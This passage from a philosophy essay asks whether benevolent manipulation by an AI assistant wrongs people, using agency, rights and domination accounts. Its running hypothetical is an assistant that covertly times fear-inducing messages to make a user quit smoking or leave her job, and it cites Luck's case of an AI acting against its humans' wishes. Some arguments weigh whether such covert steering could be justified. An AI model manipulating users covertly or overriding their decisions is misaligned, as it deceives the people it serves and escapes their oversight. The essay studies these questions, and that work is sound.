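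In version C, though, the assistant makes her more afraid than the facts warrant, and that fear is a mistake even if the choice it leads to is not. Noggle considers in a footnote cases where someone puts a person into a bad state in order to move her into a good one, which is sometimes the only way to get her there. He still calls this manipulation, and thinks that whether it is permissible depends partly on how much the final state matters and how bad the intermediate one is. So on his account, steering someone to a wise choice through a mistake is objectionable, but other reasons can outweigh the objection.

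Another case shows how hard it can be to find the mistake. In an example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden, and there is ample evidence for doing so. But Bart trusts the wrong people, and all the information he can take in favours Trump. Kelly therefore plays on his enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and Bart ends up with the right belief for a silly reason. Klenk thinks Noggle would have to call this manipulation, but is unsure himself whether it is.

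In a case Breakey (2023) discusses, Anna is arguing with Bob and tells him only accurate, relevant things that support a conclusion she believes, but she withholds certain facts because she expects them to mislead him. Breakey argues that she is still manipulating him. On Noggle's earlier account, deliberately omitting relevant information is manipulative, so whether Anna manipulates Bob depends on whether a true fact is still relevant if it will only mislead. Even the assistant in version A could do what Anna does. Suppose it leaves out that most smokers never get lung cancer, because the woman would use this as a reason to light another cigarette. It has told her nothing false, and she would reach a sounder conclusion without the fact than with it. She might still feel that it had managed her if she found out.

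In the 1996 account, the ideal settings are whatever the influencer thinks they are. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear therefore doesn't manipulate anyone, since he believes the fear is fitting, though Noggle says that what he does may be worse than manipulation. Noggle reasons that manipulation should work like lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what he says. By the same reasoning, an assistant with a wildly exaggerated view of how frightened smokers ought to be would be counselling the woman, not manipulating her, when it terrified her. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, measure the settings objectively, which avoids this result but requires a standard for how much fear is right.

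Noggle has given two explanations of why inducing mistakes wrongs people. In 1996 he wrote that a manipulator tries to thwart goals that a person has simply as a rational and moral agent, such as believing what is true and acting on her own conclusions. On this view, manipulation degrades her by treating her as less than a person. His newer explanation is that inducing mistakes is wrong because mistakes are bad. In the encyclopedia's article, which he also wrote, Noggle notes the worry that people experience manipulation as a violation, which a mistake is not. He also reports Shlomo Cohen's doubt that mistakes are bad in the right way.

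Beneficial manipulation makes this worry more pressing. If mistakes are bad only because of where they usually lead, an exaggerated fear that leads someone to give up smoking isn't bad, and the agency view becomes the welfare-only view. If mistakes are bad in themselves, the badness seems slight, since people misjudge risks every day without being wronged. The earlier explanation is better here: the woman can resent that somebody set out to make her misjudge the risk.

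### Not caring whether reasons come through

But a benefactor doesn't usually intend people to make mistakes. Klenk's example is a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He wants them to eat salad, and if they choose it for no good reason, that is at most a side effect he accepts. Klenk concludes that we should look at what manipulators fail to care about.

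Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and a manipulator doesn't care whether his method reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk's main test is whether the influencer would have picked a different method if this one had not revealed any reasons. Someone trying to persuade would have, but a manipulator would have carried on, since he chose the method because it works. Klenk adds that the chosen method must actually reveal reasons. A method does so if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this as well as arguments.

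The secret messages are true and give the woman a reason to quit, but they fail the main test if the assistant would have sent anything that would frighten her off cigarettes. Version A can fail the same test, since giving evidence is innocent on this account only if the assistant gives it because it is evidence. One of Klenk's manipulators is a politician who doesn't care about protecting the environment but gives voters good arguments for it because good arguments happen to win votes. An assistant built only to get people to quit would resemble her. It would offer evidence while evidence worked best and switch to fear as soon as fear worked better.

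That seems right as a criticism of the assistant and a warning about what it may do next week. It is less clear that the woman has a complaint about the evidence itself, which she was free to weigh and weighed correctly. Klenk argues that manipulation is wrong when it fails to cater to people's responsiveness to reasons, but only where the norms of the situation call for persuasion. He says lovers may manipulate each other "without moral residue", and parents often manipulate small children, though this becomes less acceptable as the children get better at reasoning. The woman is an adult, which suggests that the assistant owes her persuasion. Whether a very large gap in ability could put adults in the position of children is a separate dispute.

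Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the person being manipulated, and proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. Klenk asks us to imagine that she really had been. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it, even if Iago were a robot. Klenk allows that the injustice may be trivial, as in some paternalistic cases, and that the influence may be permissible overall. This is hard to reconcile with what he says about lovers. If all manipulated behaviour has some injustice behind it, then either there is a small injustice between the lovers after all or they don't really manipulate each other's behaviour.

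Marcia Baron finds the fault in the manipulator's character. She treats manipulativeness as an Aristotelian vice of going too far in influencing others, whether in how, when or whom one tries to influence, or for what ends. Someone who wants to get their way and is reckless about the means has this vice, even if they don't plan to lead anyone astray. The opposite vice belongs to a person who never offers useful advice, or who lets a drunk guest drive home. It is easy to forget in discussions of AI, but an assistant would have it if it watched the woman smoke for years and politely said nothing.

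Baron's account helps explain what sort of adviser to be, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with manipulation in particular. People also influence others too much when they use threats, or when they keep pressing sound arguments on someone who has asked them to stop. The assistant in version A could have the vice of manipulativeness, or something very like it, without ever manipulating her.

### Manipulation that protects a choice

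Many people who hold the agency view would say, more simply, that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Two cases in the encyclopedia complicate this explanation. In the first, Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away, so she ends up living by her own decision. In the second, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own beliefs, which leaves her more capable of making decisions than before.

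Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it reduces autonomy could accept that Irving and the teacher did nothing wrong. But it seems that Irving should have preferred an honest way of helping Tonya if he could have found one, which needs explaining. The usual explanation is that his act was pro tanto wrong because it undermined her autonomy for a short time, but right on balance because it strengthened her autonomy over a longer one.

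This explanation treats a person's autonomy as a quantity that we may reduce now in order to increase it later. Some philosophers reject that, and Renzo's account gives one reason to. If Irving wrongs Tonya by using her agency for an end of his, her later independence doesn't cancel the wrong, just as repaying stolen money with interest doesn't erase the theft. The benefit may still outweigh the wrong and so justify what he did, but the wrong would be no smaller, and he might owe her an explanation afterwards.

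Cohen would deny that manipulation has to have any downside, and he could explain our preference for an honest method by the side effects of manipulation. Tonya has just escaped a controlling man, and she might be devastated to discover that her friend had been manipulating her too. That explains the actual case well. To find out whether we have any other reason to prefer honesty, we would have to imagine that she could never discover the manipulation, and people's judgements about such cases are not very steady.

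Irving holds Tonya to a decision she has already made, while the teacher acts on a judgement about what the student would be better off becoming. The smoker's case is closer to Tonya's, although the smoker had never got as far as quitting. Steering her out of her job would be more like what the teacher did, but without the excuse that it would make her a better judge of such questions in future.

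### Buss's objection

Sarah Buss disagrees with this approach. She argued in 2005 that when we are obliged not to manipulate or deceive each other, this has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Manipulation, she says, normally depends on the target making her own choice. The woman in the cigarette example, for instance, threw them away herself. Buss also denies that autonomous people would refuse to be manipulated if they thought about it rationally, because manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by methods we could fairly call manipulative.

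One reply to the point about choice is that autonomy includes more than the ability to choose. A person with false information can still choose, but she is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen. Darwall's *Value of Autonomy* distinguishes four kinds of autonomy. Agential autonomy requires only that one's behaviour be genuinely one's own action. Rational autonomy means acting on what one takes to be the weightiest reasons, personal autonomy on one's most cherished values, and moral autonomy on one's moral convictions. Manipulation can damage the other three without affecting agential autonomy.

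When manipulation is beneficial, however, these distinctions help Buss as much as her critics. Before the messages, the woman smoked against her own judgement about what she had most reason to do, and probably against what she valued most. Afterwards her conduct matched both. If the assistant damaged her rational autonomy, it did so by inflating her fear, so that she acted from that fear and not simply on the reasons she accepted.

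Renzo has a better answer. He agrees with Buss that manipulated people still make choices, but on his account the manipulator uses their agency by leaving it intact, so the fact that they still choose is part of what makes manipulation wrong. Buss's argument works well against the view that manipulation removes autonomy, but much less well against the view that it misuses agency.

Her point about what autonomous people would accept is harder to answer. Tillman observes in *Ethical Seduction* that we sometimes want other people to sweep us off our feet, and argues that seduction is neither good nor bad in itself. *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, however, argues from autonomy that some seduction is always presumptively immoral, even without force, fraud or taking advantage of someone's desperation. A defender of the agency view can also say that the manipulation an autonomous person would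 accept is not the wrongful kind.

That reply is a concession, because it makes the wrong depend on what people would accept and from whom. Two people who are flirting know roughly what is going on, and either can usually walk away. The woman didn't know that her assistant was choosing its moments to influence her. She might have accepted this, as many smokers would. But an assistant that thought so could have asked her, and then it would have been doing what it does in version B. If it kept quiet because it expected her to refuse, Buss's argument doesn't justify what it did.

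Sophie Gibert rejects all accounts of this kind for a different reason. She holds that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some independent right.

### How much the wrong weighs

If the agency view is correct, the secret messages were pro tanto wrong, but they may also have given the woman ten more years with her daughter. So far, the view doesn't determine whether those years outweigh the wrong. Noggle admitted in 1996 that a full answer would need a general theory of how duties and consequences interact, which he didn't have.

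Michael Cholbi offers a way to rank the wrongs. He thinks paternalism in general is worse the more the paternalist substitutes his own agency for the other person's, and the more mistrust he shows in her ability to reason. Cholbi divides that ability into three powers. Recognition is the power to see that an option is worth considering, discrimination is roughly the power to judge between options, and satisfaction is the power to carry out the chosen option. LSE's *Identity Threat* applies this scheme to Ursula, whom Tina wants to steer for her own good. Ursula has most reason to resent a plan that removes an option from those she can think about, and least reason to resent interference with how she pursues an option she is already committed to. This is because what we consider worth choosing is closely connected to what we value, while anyone who shares our aim has reason to want us to pursue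 it efficiently.

By this ranking, the secret messages are a fairly mild wrong, because they interfered mainly with how the woman carried out an aim she already had. Secretly steering her out of her job would be worse, and arranging their conversations so that staying in the job never came up would be worse still. Mistrust also matters. The assistant in version C appealed to fear without first trying evidence, as if she could not have responded to evidence. If it had already spent a year talking to her honestly without success, its low opinion of her willpower would be less insulting.

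Dowding and Oprea propose another measure of how manipulative an influence is, a "hypothetical disclosure test". We can apply it here by imagining that the assistant told the woman what it was doing and why. It manipulated her only slightly if she would not mind and would keep reading the messages, and a good deal if she would be furious.

But we can't work out from an order of seriousness when a benefit is large enough. A defender of the view first has to say which benefit counts. In the job example, covert steering beat open persuasion by 2.6 when the assistant was 95% likely to be right. Only that difference counts, since the woman could have had the rest honestly. Likewise, if evidence would have persuaded her to stop smoking six months later, the benefit that has to justify the secret messages is six months without cigarettes, not ten years of life.

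The defender must also say whether manipulation is a greater wrong when the decision is more important. If every act of manipulation were equally wrong, an AI could never justifiably trick people into flossing but could trick them into changing careers whenever enough was at stake, which seems backwards. Cholbi's ranking suggests that the wrong grows as the manipulation gets closer to what a person values and how she sees herself. Large benefits would then often come with large wrongs, but not always. Quitting smoking, for example, would greatly improve the woman's health and change little about what she cares about. A defender who accepts this could excuse the secret messages if evidence had failed to persuade her, and still object to manipulating her into leaving her job, even if the job was shortening her life just as surely as smoking was.

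## The view that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes another right

The woman who stopped smoking might have a simpler complaint than the ones the agency view offers her. The assistant used what she had told it about her daughter and her bad evenings to decide when to message her. If a friend had read her diary to work out how to get her off cigarettes, she could object that the diary was private and he had no right to read it, without any theory of what manipulation does to people's reasoning.

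On the rights view, every sound complaint about being manipulated is a complaint that another right was infringed. Sophie Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, defends a version she calls the Reductive View. She holds that manipulation is wrong if and only if, and because, it influences how someone decides what to do in a way that infringes one of that person's other rights against interference. Merely giving someone more reasons doesn't count as influence of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that the wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights".

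People sometimes call rights against interference "autonomy rights", which makes this view sound like the agency view. Gibert rejects the connection in her introduction in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023). She writes that these rights may or may not rest on our capacity for autonomous action, but they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. For example, a stranger who walks through someone's garden infringes the owner's right to keep strangers out, even if the owner is asleep upstairs with no decisions to make.

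Denying that manipulation has a wrong of its own does not imply the welfare-only view, because an act can infringe a right without doing harm. The friend with the diary infringes a right and leaves the woman better off. An act can also do harm without infringing a right. In one of Gibert's cases, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the suits' high prices make him willing to pay more for a tie. He goes home slightly poorer, but Gibert thinks the saleswoman did not wrong him.

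### Cases where manipulation seems permissible

Gibert takes her examples from sales, negotiation, law and games. In each, someone makes another person's reasoning worse by almost any standard, but does no substantial harm and infringes no right that we would otherwise recognise. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness, hoping to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he starts taking foolish risks. If making someone's reasoning worse were wrong in itself, both would have done something at least pro tanto wrong, but Gibert's intuition is that they haven't.

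She also compares two ways of manipulating a man in a negotiation. She thinks it is permissible to play to his ego, but not to dredge up sensitive information about him so that he will be too ashamed to bargain well. Both tactics make him reason badly. The obvious difference is that the shaming also invades his privacy, which is what we would expect if the Reductive View were correct.

Another case is meant to show that manipulation can involve no wrong at all, not even one that is outweighed. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Gibert points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology afterwards.

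### Parmer's reply

Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, thinks that Gibert has aimed at the wrong claim. She asks whether the wrong of manipulation is basic, meaning that we can explain it without using moral terms such as "right". Parmer thinks it matters more whether manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that something essential to manipulation makes it wrong unless a special justification outweighs or cancels the wrong. This is close to what other philosophers call presumptive wrongness. An answer to one question does not settle the other:

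| What makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong | Is it wrong by default? | Can we explain the wrong without moral terms? |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the target reason worse | Yes | Yes |
| It fails to respect the target as an equal | Yes | No |
| It causes more pain than pleasure | No | Yes |
| It infringes some other right | No | No |

If Gibert's examples work, they count against both views on which manipulation is wrong by default. But as Parmer points out, they don't count against a view that judges manipulation by pleasure and pain. So the examples alone can't show that rights explain the wrong better than welfare does. To show that, Gibert needs cases like the diary, in which a person benefits and still has a complaint.

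Parmer also doubts that the examples work. Some writers on negotiation say the parties should look for an agreement that suits them both and not bluff or mislead each other. American judges can exclude relevant evidence if it is too likely to mislead the jury. Rugby penalises players who fake injuries. These cases show that people disagree about manipulation in competitive settings, though a rule against faking an injury is little evidence about whether taunting an opponent is wrong.

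Parmer argues that even if the tactics are permissible, a convention may make them so. Knocking someone out is wrong by default, even though boxers may do it to each other. Conventions of this kind often serve a common good. For example, some people defend letting lawyers keep quiet about evidence that damages their case, because a duty to disclose it would discourage them from investigating and leave trials with less evidence. People who join such an activity give up their claim not to be manipulated within it.

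Gibert objects that they would then have given up any complaint about the shaming too. A defender of the convention has to say that they gave up only a claim against manipulation that infringes no other right, and it is mysterious why the effect of joining a negotiation would be so selective. Parmer replies that permission always works selectively. If I let you into my house and you break down a door, I can complain about the damage but not about trespass. Likewise, the shamed man can complain that the negotiator invaded his privacy, but not that she manipulated him. Parmer argues similarly that the police don't owe the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, even though locking people up is wrong by default.

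The appeal to convention fits basketball well, since both players know what sort of contest they are in. It fits the shop less well, because a man who wants a tie may not know he has entered a contest. But Gibert's intuition is also least secure in the shop case, since many customers would be annoyed to learn why they saw the suits first. Her examples are probably too weak to show that manipulation is never wrong as such, although Parmer's replies don't prove that it ever is.

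No competitive convention covers the smoker, and she has done nothing to forfeit her claims. On Parmer's view, the secret messages therefore needed a justification, which the benefit to her health may have supplied, whereas on Gibert's view they needed one only if they infringed some other right.

### Which right the assistant infringed

Privacy is the most obvious right that the assistant might have infringed, but whether it did depends on the details. If the woman told the assistant about her life so that it could help her live better, she may already have permitted this use of what she said. An assistant that knew none of her secrets could also have guessed that people are tired at eleven at night and that mothers worry about their children. It might have sent much the same messages, and she would probably have objected to them just as much.

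Another candidate is the right not to be misled. Gibert relies on it in a case where Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom. Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is not tall, that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. The assistant's messages were also true, but the conclusion it wanted the woman to draw, that she should quit, was correct. It may have misled her about why it sent them when it did, if she was entitled to expect an explanation. Her exaggerated fear may also have misled her about the size of the risk. But a right that protected people from misleading feelings as well as false beliefs would start to look like a right not to be manipulated.

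Parmer calls it ad hoc to claim a right not to be misled while denying a right not to be manipulated, especially as Gibert offers no general theory of rights against interference. This criticism seems harsh in Tom's case, since people believed in a duty not to mislead long before anyone needed one to defend the Reductive View. It is stronger if a defender must broaden the right to cover the smoker.

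### A right to mental integrity

A right to mental integrity would protect the mind as the right to bodily integrity protects the body. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) discuss a legal version of this right, by analogy with the right against significant interference with one's body without consent.

Such a right appeals partly because changing what someone wants seems worse than stopping her from getting it. In *Two Ways to Frustrate a Desire*, Birks and Douglas (2017) imagine that Andrew has made a cup of tea and Beata thinks caffeine is bad for him. She could pour the tea into a plant pot, or release a spray that removes his desire for it as he lifts the cup. They suspect that many people would find the spray worse in one respect. They compare this with bodily interference, where locking someone in a room is typically less serious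 than operating on him without his consent.

The difficulty is that ordinary conversation also changes what people want. Suppose Betty tells Andy, correctly, that tea is bad for his health, and he stops wanting it. She has altered his desire from within, but it is implausible that this is worse than pouring his tea away. Birks and Douglas find it most plausible that the spray differs from Betty's information because only the information engages the person's own autonomous thought. They don't think the difference is that the spray bypasses the senses, because hypnosis works through the eyes and ears and seems just as objectionable. They also don't think it is that the spray is irresistible, because a good enough reason may be irresistible too.

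They then tentatively weaken the principle. Drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, they suggest that autonomous thought may have no value in itself when it sustains a desire that is bad, all things considered. Changing such a desire from within would then be no worse than blocking it, and they think the desire to smoke is often bad in this way. If so, the woman may have no more reason to resent the messages than to resent an assistant that secretly cancelled her cigarette orders. She would still have a complaint, since Birks and Douglas think that pouring away Andrew's tea is plausibly also pro tanto wrong. But their principle may not apply to her at all, because they set aside interference that works through a competing desire or some other mental state, and the assistant worked on her fear.

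It would be odd for a right to depend on the value of the desire in this way, since a man who lets his car rust still owns it. If people lost their protection whenever a desire was bad for them, a benevolent AI would be free to alter the desires it had most reason to alter.

In 2017, Birks and Douglas knew of no plausible explanation of why people would have a right against interference with their thought whatever its value. Douglas (2026), in *Protecting Minds*, now defends a right against mental interference by appealing to cases in which influencing someone's mind seems to wrong her, and to self-ownership, the idea that each person belongs to herself. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) describes the right as a protection against actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the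 change. Douglas thinks that subliminal images and conditioning, such as the use of loot boxes (randomised prizes) in computer games, can infringe it.

This definition allows for ordinary conversation. Honest argument is sensitive to reasons, and most small talk and charm change people's minds too little to count. The secret messages are harder to classify. Together they altered the woman's mind enough to end a habit of many years, though each may have done very little. The sale of the air purifier suggests that the process was insensitive to reasons, since the same fear at the same hour could also make her buy a machine she had no reason to buy. But her fear was partly a response to a real danger, and messages about a trivial risk would presumably have frightened her much less.

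A conference abstract in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026 final* (2026) bases the right on people's ability to protect themselves. High-pressure selling is part of life where we have adequate defences against it. It becomes wrong, even without deception, coercion or harm, when salespeople can give us beliefs and desires in ways that "overawe our mental defenses". By this standard, a tactic permissible for a shop assistant might be wrong for an AI that has learned, from daily conversation, when a person's resistance is lowest.

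Gibert could accept a right to mental integrity, but it would be hard to square with her own examples. Seeing the suits first changes what a customer will pay through a process that is insensitive to reasons, so she would have to say that the change is too small to matter. Her view would also move closer to the agency view, since both would object to influence that bypasses a person's reasons. The two views would still differ in scope, because a right to mental integrity also covers drugs and brain implants, and may not cover nagging, which can make people give in without changing their minds.

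### What consent removes

People can waive many of their rights, which gives the rights view a simple account of version B, in which the woman agreed to receive photographs of her daughter. On this view, she waived whatever right the photographs would otherwise have infringed, just as a patient who consents to surgery waives the right not to be cut, so there is no wrong for the benefits to outweigh. A theory based only on her reasoning can't easily explain why her agreement makes such a difference, because her thoughts and feelings on a given evening might be exactly the same as in version C.

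A person who waives a right waives it only for what she agreed to. If she lets an AI assistant send her reminders about cigarettes, she hasn't also allowed it to steer her out of her job. She doesn't waive the right by being glad afterwards, or because she would have agreed if asked. Designers of such an assistant face the practical problem of deciding how specific her agreement has to be.

As on the agency view, a large enough benefit may justify infringing a right that a person hasn't waived, just as a stranger may break into a house to rescue someone from a fire.

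### When no other right is at stake

Suppose the woman has let the assistant use all its information about her for any purpose that helps her. To get her to see a dentist soon, it lists the earliest appointment first, because she tends to pick whatever comes first. It has told her nothing false and has barely changed her mind about anything. On Gibert's view, it has probably not wronged her, and it has no moral reason to choose another method unless that method would have better effects. A welfarist would agree, though only because the result was good. If the early appointment had turned out badly for her, Gibert, like the welfarist, could criticise the assistant for that, because her view concerns only what makes manipulation wrong apart from its bad effects.

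According to the encyclopedia, defenders of the Reductive View must find an infringed right in every clearly wrongful case and have independent reason to believe that each of those rights exists. It also cites Massimo Renzo's 2025 paper *Manipulation and Practical Agency* for further criticism of Gibert. Renzo's view that manipulators wrong people by using their agency conflicts with hers. If the assistant used the woman in this way when it listed the appointments, it wronged her a little, whatever she had agreed to about her data. Gibert could reply that people have a right not to be used like that, but this would amount to a right against manipulation.

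Guilt trips are a harder test for this view because they are so common. A mother makes her adult son feel guilty so he will come home for the holidays. She doesn't lie to him or invade his privacy, and the guilt is no worse than he has felt many times before. Most people would call this manipulative and think it slightly wrong. Gibert has to say they are mistaken, or that they are objecting to something else, such as unkindness. Parmer replies that complaints about manipulation are very common, and that Gibert has to explain why so many people misdescribe what bothers them.

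A defender of this view could say that manipulators so often lie or pry that people have come to blame the manipulation itself. That is plausible for lies and stolen secrets, but it doesn't explain why people object to guilt trips, which often involve neither. An assistant could guilt-trip a smoker into quitting by remarking every evening, openly and truthfully, on how worried her daughter had looked. The smoker seems to have grounds for complaint, even though it is difficult to name another right that the remarks would infringe.

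## The view that benevolent steering is an objectionable form of power

Suppose an AI assistant tries to get a smoker to quit by remarking every evening on how worried her daughter looked. The smoker might ask who put the assistant in charge, without caring which of her rights the remarks infringe. The decision to keep smoking is hers, and the assistant has started to manage how she makes it. This complaint leads to two objections to benevolent steering, neither of which depends on harm or on how the influence works in her mind. The first is that steering a competent adult for her own good insults her, because it puts someone else's judgement in place of hers. The second, the power view, is that people have reason to object to power over them that they cannot check, even when whoever holds it is kind.

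### Paternalism as an insult

On Seana Shiffrin's account, a paternalist substitutes her own judgement or agency for someone else's, on a matter legitimately his to control, because she thinks hers is better. The secret messages in version C easily fit this account. Jonathan Quong puts more weight on the paternalist's low opinion of the other person. He argues that someone who steers a man because she doubts he can manage a decision himself treats him as if he lacked the ability to plan and pursue a life of his own, an ability that free and equal citizens ought to credit each other with.

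Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* holds that paternalism is objectionable because it expresses the idea that the paternalist knows better, and that it is wrong "in the same way that an insult is wrong". Paternalism need not involve force. Cornell cites Peter de Marneffe's example of a government that offers gay people free psychotherapy to change their sexual orientation, hoping to make their lives happier. Nobody has to accept the offer, but it is easy to see why it would offend.

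Cornell's version fits the nightly remarks about the daughter. They openly imply that the woman needs someone to supervise her, which may be why people object to guilt trips that involve no lying or prying. The secret messages don't imply this to her unless she finds out about them. Quong's version fits them better, because on his view the offence is acting on a low opinion of someone, whether or not she hears of it. If the assistant has no opinions, the low opinion may belong to the company that built it, which decided that plain evidence would not be enough for its customers.

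Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Sunstein's work in The New York Review of Books, accepts that nudging is a very mild form of paternalism, since it concerns means and not ends, and people can always opt out. He worries about self-respect. People take some pride in running their own lives, even though they often do it badly, and Waldron would rather someone helped him become a better chooser than exploited his poor intuitions for his benefit. The woman in version C may well be proud of having quit, but her pride rests partly on a mistake, because she doesn't know how much the assistant contributed. If self-respect is only a feeling, she loses nothing until she finds out, and a welfarist can count the loss then. Waldron has a separate objection only if it also matters whether she earned the pride.

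### When the AI really does know better

The assistant had some reason to doubt the woman's willpower, since she had put off quitting for years. Sarah Conly, who defends paternalistic laws, would not find it insulting to act on such facts. Conly thinks that people generally reason poorly, and that their autonomy is not valuable enough to justify leaving them to suffer for their mistakes. She thinks respecting choices in this way can become an excuse for inhumanity. But she prefers open bans to nudges, which she considers manipulative, so her argument supports taking cigarettes off the market more clearly than it supports version C.

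Jason Hanna also rejects the charge of insult, holding that paternalism as such is not disrespectful and that a benefit to the person always counts in favour of an intervention. A defender of this position can add that laws to protect other people often rest on equally unflattering judgements. A ban on using a phone while driving assumes that drivers misjudge when it is safe, and few drivers take offence. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues against Quong that the state does not deny or diminish anyone's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgement about their reasoning or willpower.

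These replies seriously weaken Quong's version. If the assistant believes correctly, and on good evidence, that the woman won't quit without help, it's hard to say what it has wrongly denied about her. A true remark can still be insulting, as when a guest tells his host that she is the worst cook he knows, but the insult lies in saying it. An assistant could avoid insulting her by being tactful or by keeping quiet, as it does in version C.

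Suppose, however, that a grandmaster sees a friend about to blunder in a chess game and reaches over to make a better move for him. Both know the grandmaster is the stronger player, and the move may even win the game, but the friend can still object that it was his turn. His complaint is about who had the authority to decide, and the grandmaster can't answer it by proving that the move was good. The smoker can make the same complaint however good the assistant's judgement is. Shiffrin's account already allows for this complaint, because the account applies only to matters that are legitimately the other person's to control.

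Anyone who makes this complaint needs to explain where a person's authority over her own decisions comes from. If it came from being the best judge, doctors could overrule their patients about treatment. But a competent adult may refuse an operation even when her doctor is right that she needs it. Competence matters, since small children and people with advanced dementia cannot make such decisions, but it seems to work as a threshold. The woman was above the threshold before anyone built the assistant, and a cleverer assistant would not change that.

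Conly or Hanna could reply that the threshold is only a useful rule for human beings, who would abuse any exceptions. The idea of an insult doesn't help to answer them, so the objection to steering now rests entirely on a claim to decide one's own affairs. That claim looks much like the kind of independent right that Gibert says must lie behind any wrongful manipulation.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit offers a different reason for caring who decides, which he traces to the ancient Roman idea of a free person. A slave with a kindly master might do as he pleased all his life, but only because his master let him. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares such power to a doorkeeper's. Every door may be open, but if the doorkeeper can close any of them at will, people walk through only with his permission. Pettit calls being subject to such power domination,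 and he equates freedom with its absence.

Pettit defines interference with another person's choice as removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it, which includes manipulating how the person perceives or understands it. An agent dominates someone in a choice if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. Paternalism therefore counts as domination. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Pettit as calling it "an exemplar of domination", because the paternalist acts on his own interpretation of the other person's interests and discounts hers.

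The reminders the woman asked for in version B are different. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may thank a friend for locking up the drinks cupboard. The friend who holds the key need not dominate him if he controls the arrangement and can get the key back on terms he set. Likewise, the woman keeps control over the photographs if she can stop them.

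Version A, in which the assistant only gives evidence, may be no better than version C by this standard. If the assistant could have switched to secret messages without anyone noticing, the woman depended on its goodwill even while it was being honest. On the power view, the main objection is therefore to this dependence rather than to manipulation. A company could not fully answer that objection by resolving to use only evidence, because the company could change its mind. It would have to give someone else the means to find out what the assistant was doing and to stop it.

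Friends can manipulate each other, but Pettit (2026) does not have to call every friendship a form of slavery, which would be absurd, because he does not demand complete protection. In *Domination and Subordination*, he allows that social norms and the prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain the powerful. A scheming friend, for example, risks losing the friendship. Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

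Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that unused power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely, so a reliably kind master would take away very little. One reply is that people change their behaviour to suit the powerful before anyone interferes. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, in case advertisements on other devices give away the surprise. The smoker might stop mentioning her bad evenings if she suspected how the assistant used them. But this reply works only when people know about the power or suspect it. When they don't, Pettit has to insist that depending on someone's goodwill is objectionable in itself, and this is where he and his critics disagree.

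Luck accepts that a benevolent and far more intelligent AI would dominate us but doubts that this would be so bad. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that living with such an AI would make us like the pets of a kind owner. Luck points out that the same argument gives people a reason to hope that God does not exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. He then imagines that humans, corrupted by luxury, set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them, and that an AI able to act against their interests stops them. Most of us would prefer that AI to an obedient one. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some dominating power over their children, because without it the children would lose care and intimacy, which matter more than freedom from that power.

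Neither example does much to defend the assistant. The AI in Luck's story protects the aliens, so it isn't acting paternalistically, and Luck says he is not arguing that adults are like children. The examples do show that domination can be worth accepting, but it remains pro tanto objectionable, which is probably all Pettit needs for the smoker's case.

It is also unclear whether an AI can dominate anyone. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot, because they have no wills. Pettit says that a dominating agent must be aware of its power, although the person it dominates need not be. Niko Kolodny thinks the more serious complaint is being set beneath another person in a hierarchy, and he applies it only to relations between individual human beings. If the assistant has no will or awareness, the power belongs to the company that can change its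 instructions. Sparks and Jayaram accept a version of this, and say that a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans can still dominate its customers unless they can challenge the decisions.

### Why a wider gap makes the complaint stronger

On the power view, a wide gap in ability makes steering more objectionable, whereas the argument from lost parity holds that such a gap leaves only outcomes to judge. Pettit says that domination varies with, among other things, the ways the stronger party can interfere, how difficult or dangerous interfering would be, and whether its advantage is lasting or a stroke of luck. An AI that understood the woman far better than she understood it would have more ways to influence her and less risk of being noticed. Its advantage would last as long as she kept talking to it. She would also find its influence harder to contest because it would be harder to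 detect.

Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They hold that manipulation is wrong partly because it undermines people's autonomy and partly because manipulators treat the people they manipulate as subordinates. They think this disrespect is greater when the manipulation is more likely to succeed. Otherwise, the target of a failed attempt that was unlikely to work would have almost as serious a complaint as the victim of one that was certain to work, which is implausible. Benn and Lazar were writing in 2021 about targeted advertising and recommendation systems, and they thought online advertising had too little effect on each individual to be a grave wrong. By the same reasoning, a highly reliable manipulator is worse than those advertisers, even if it means well.

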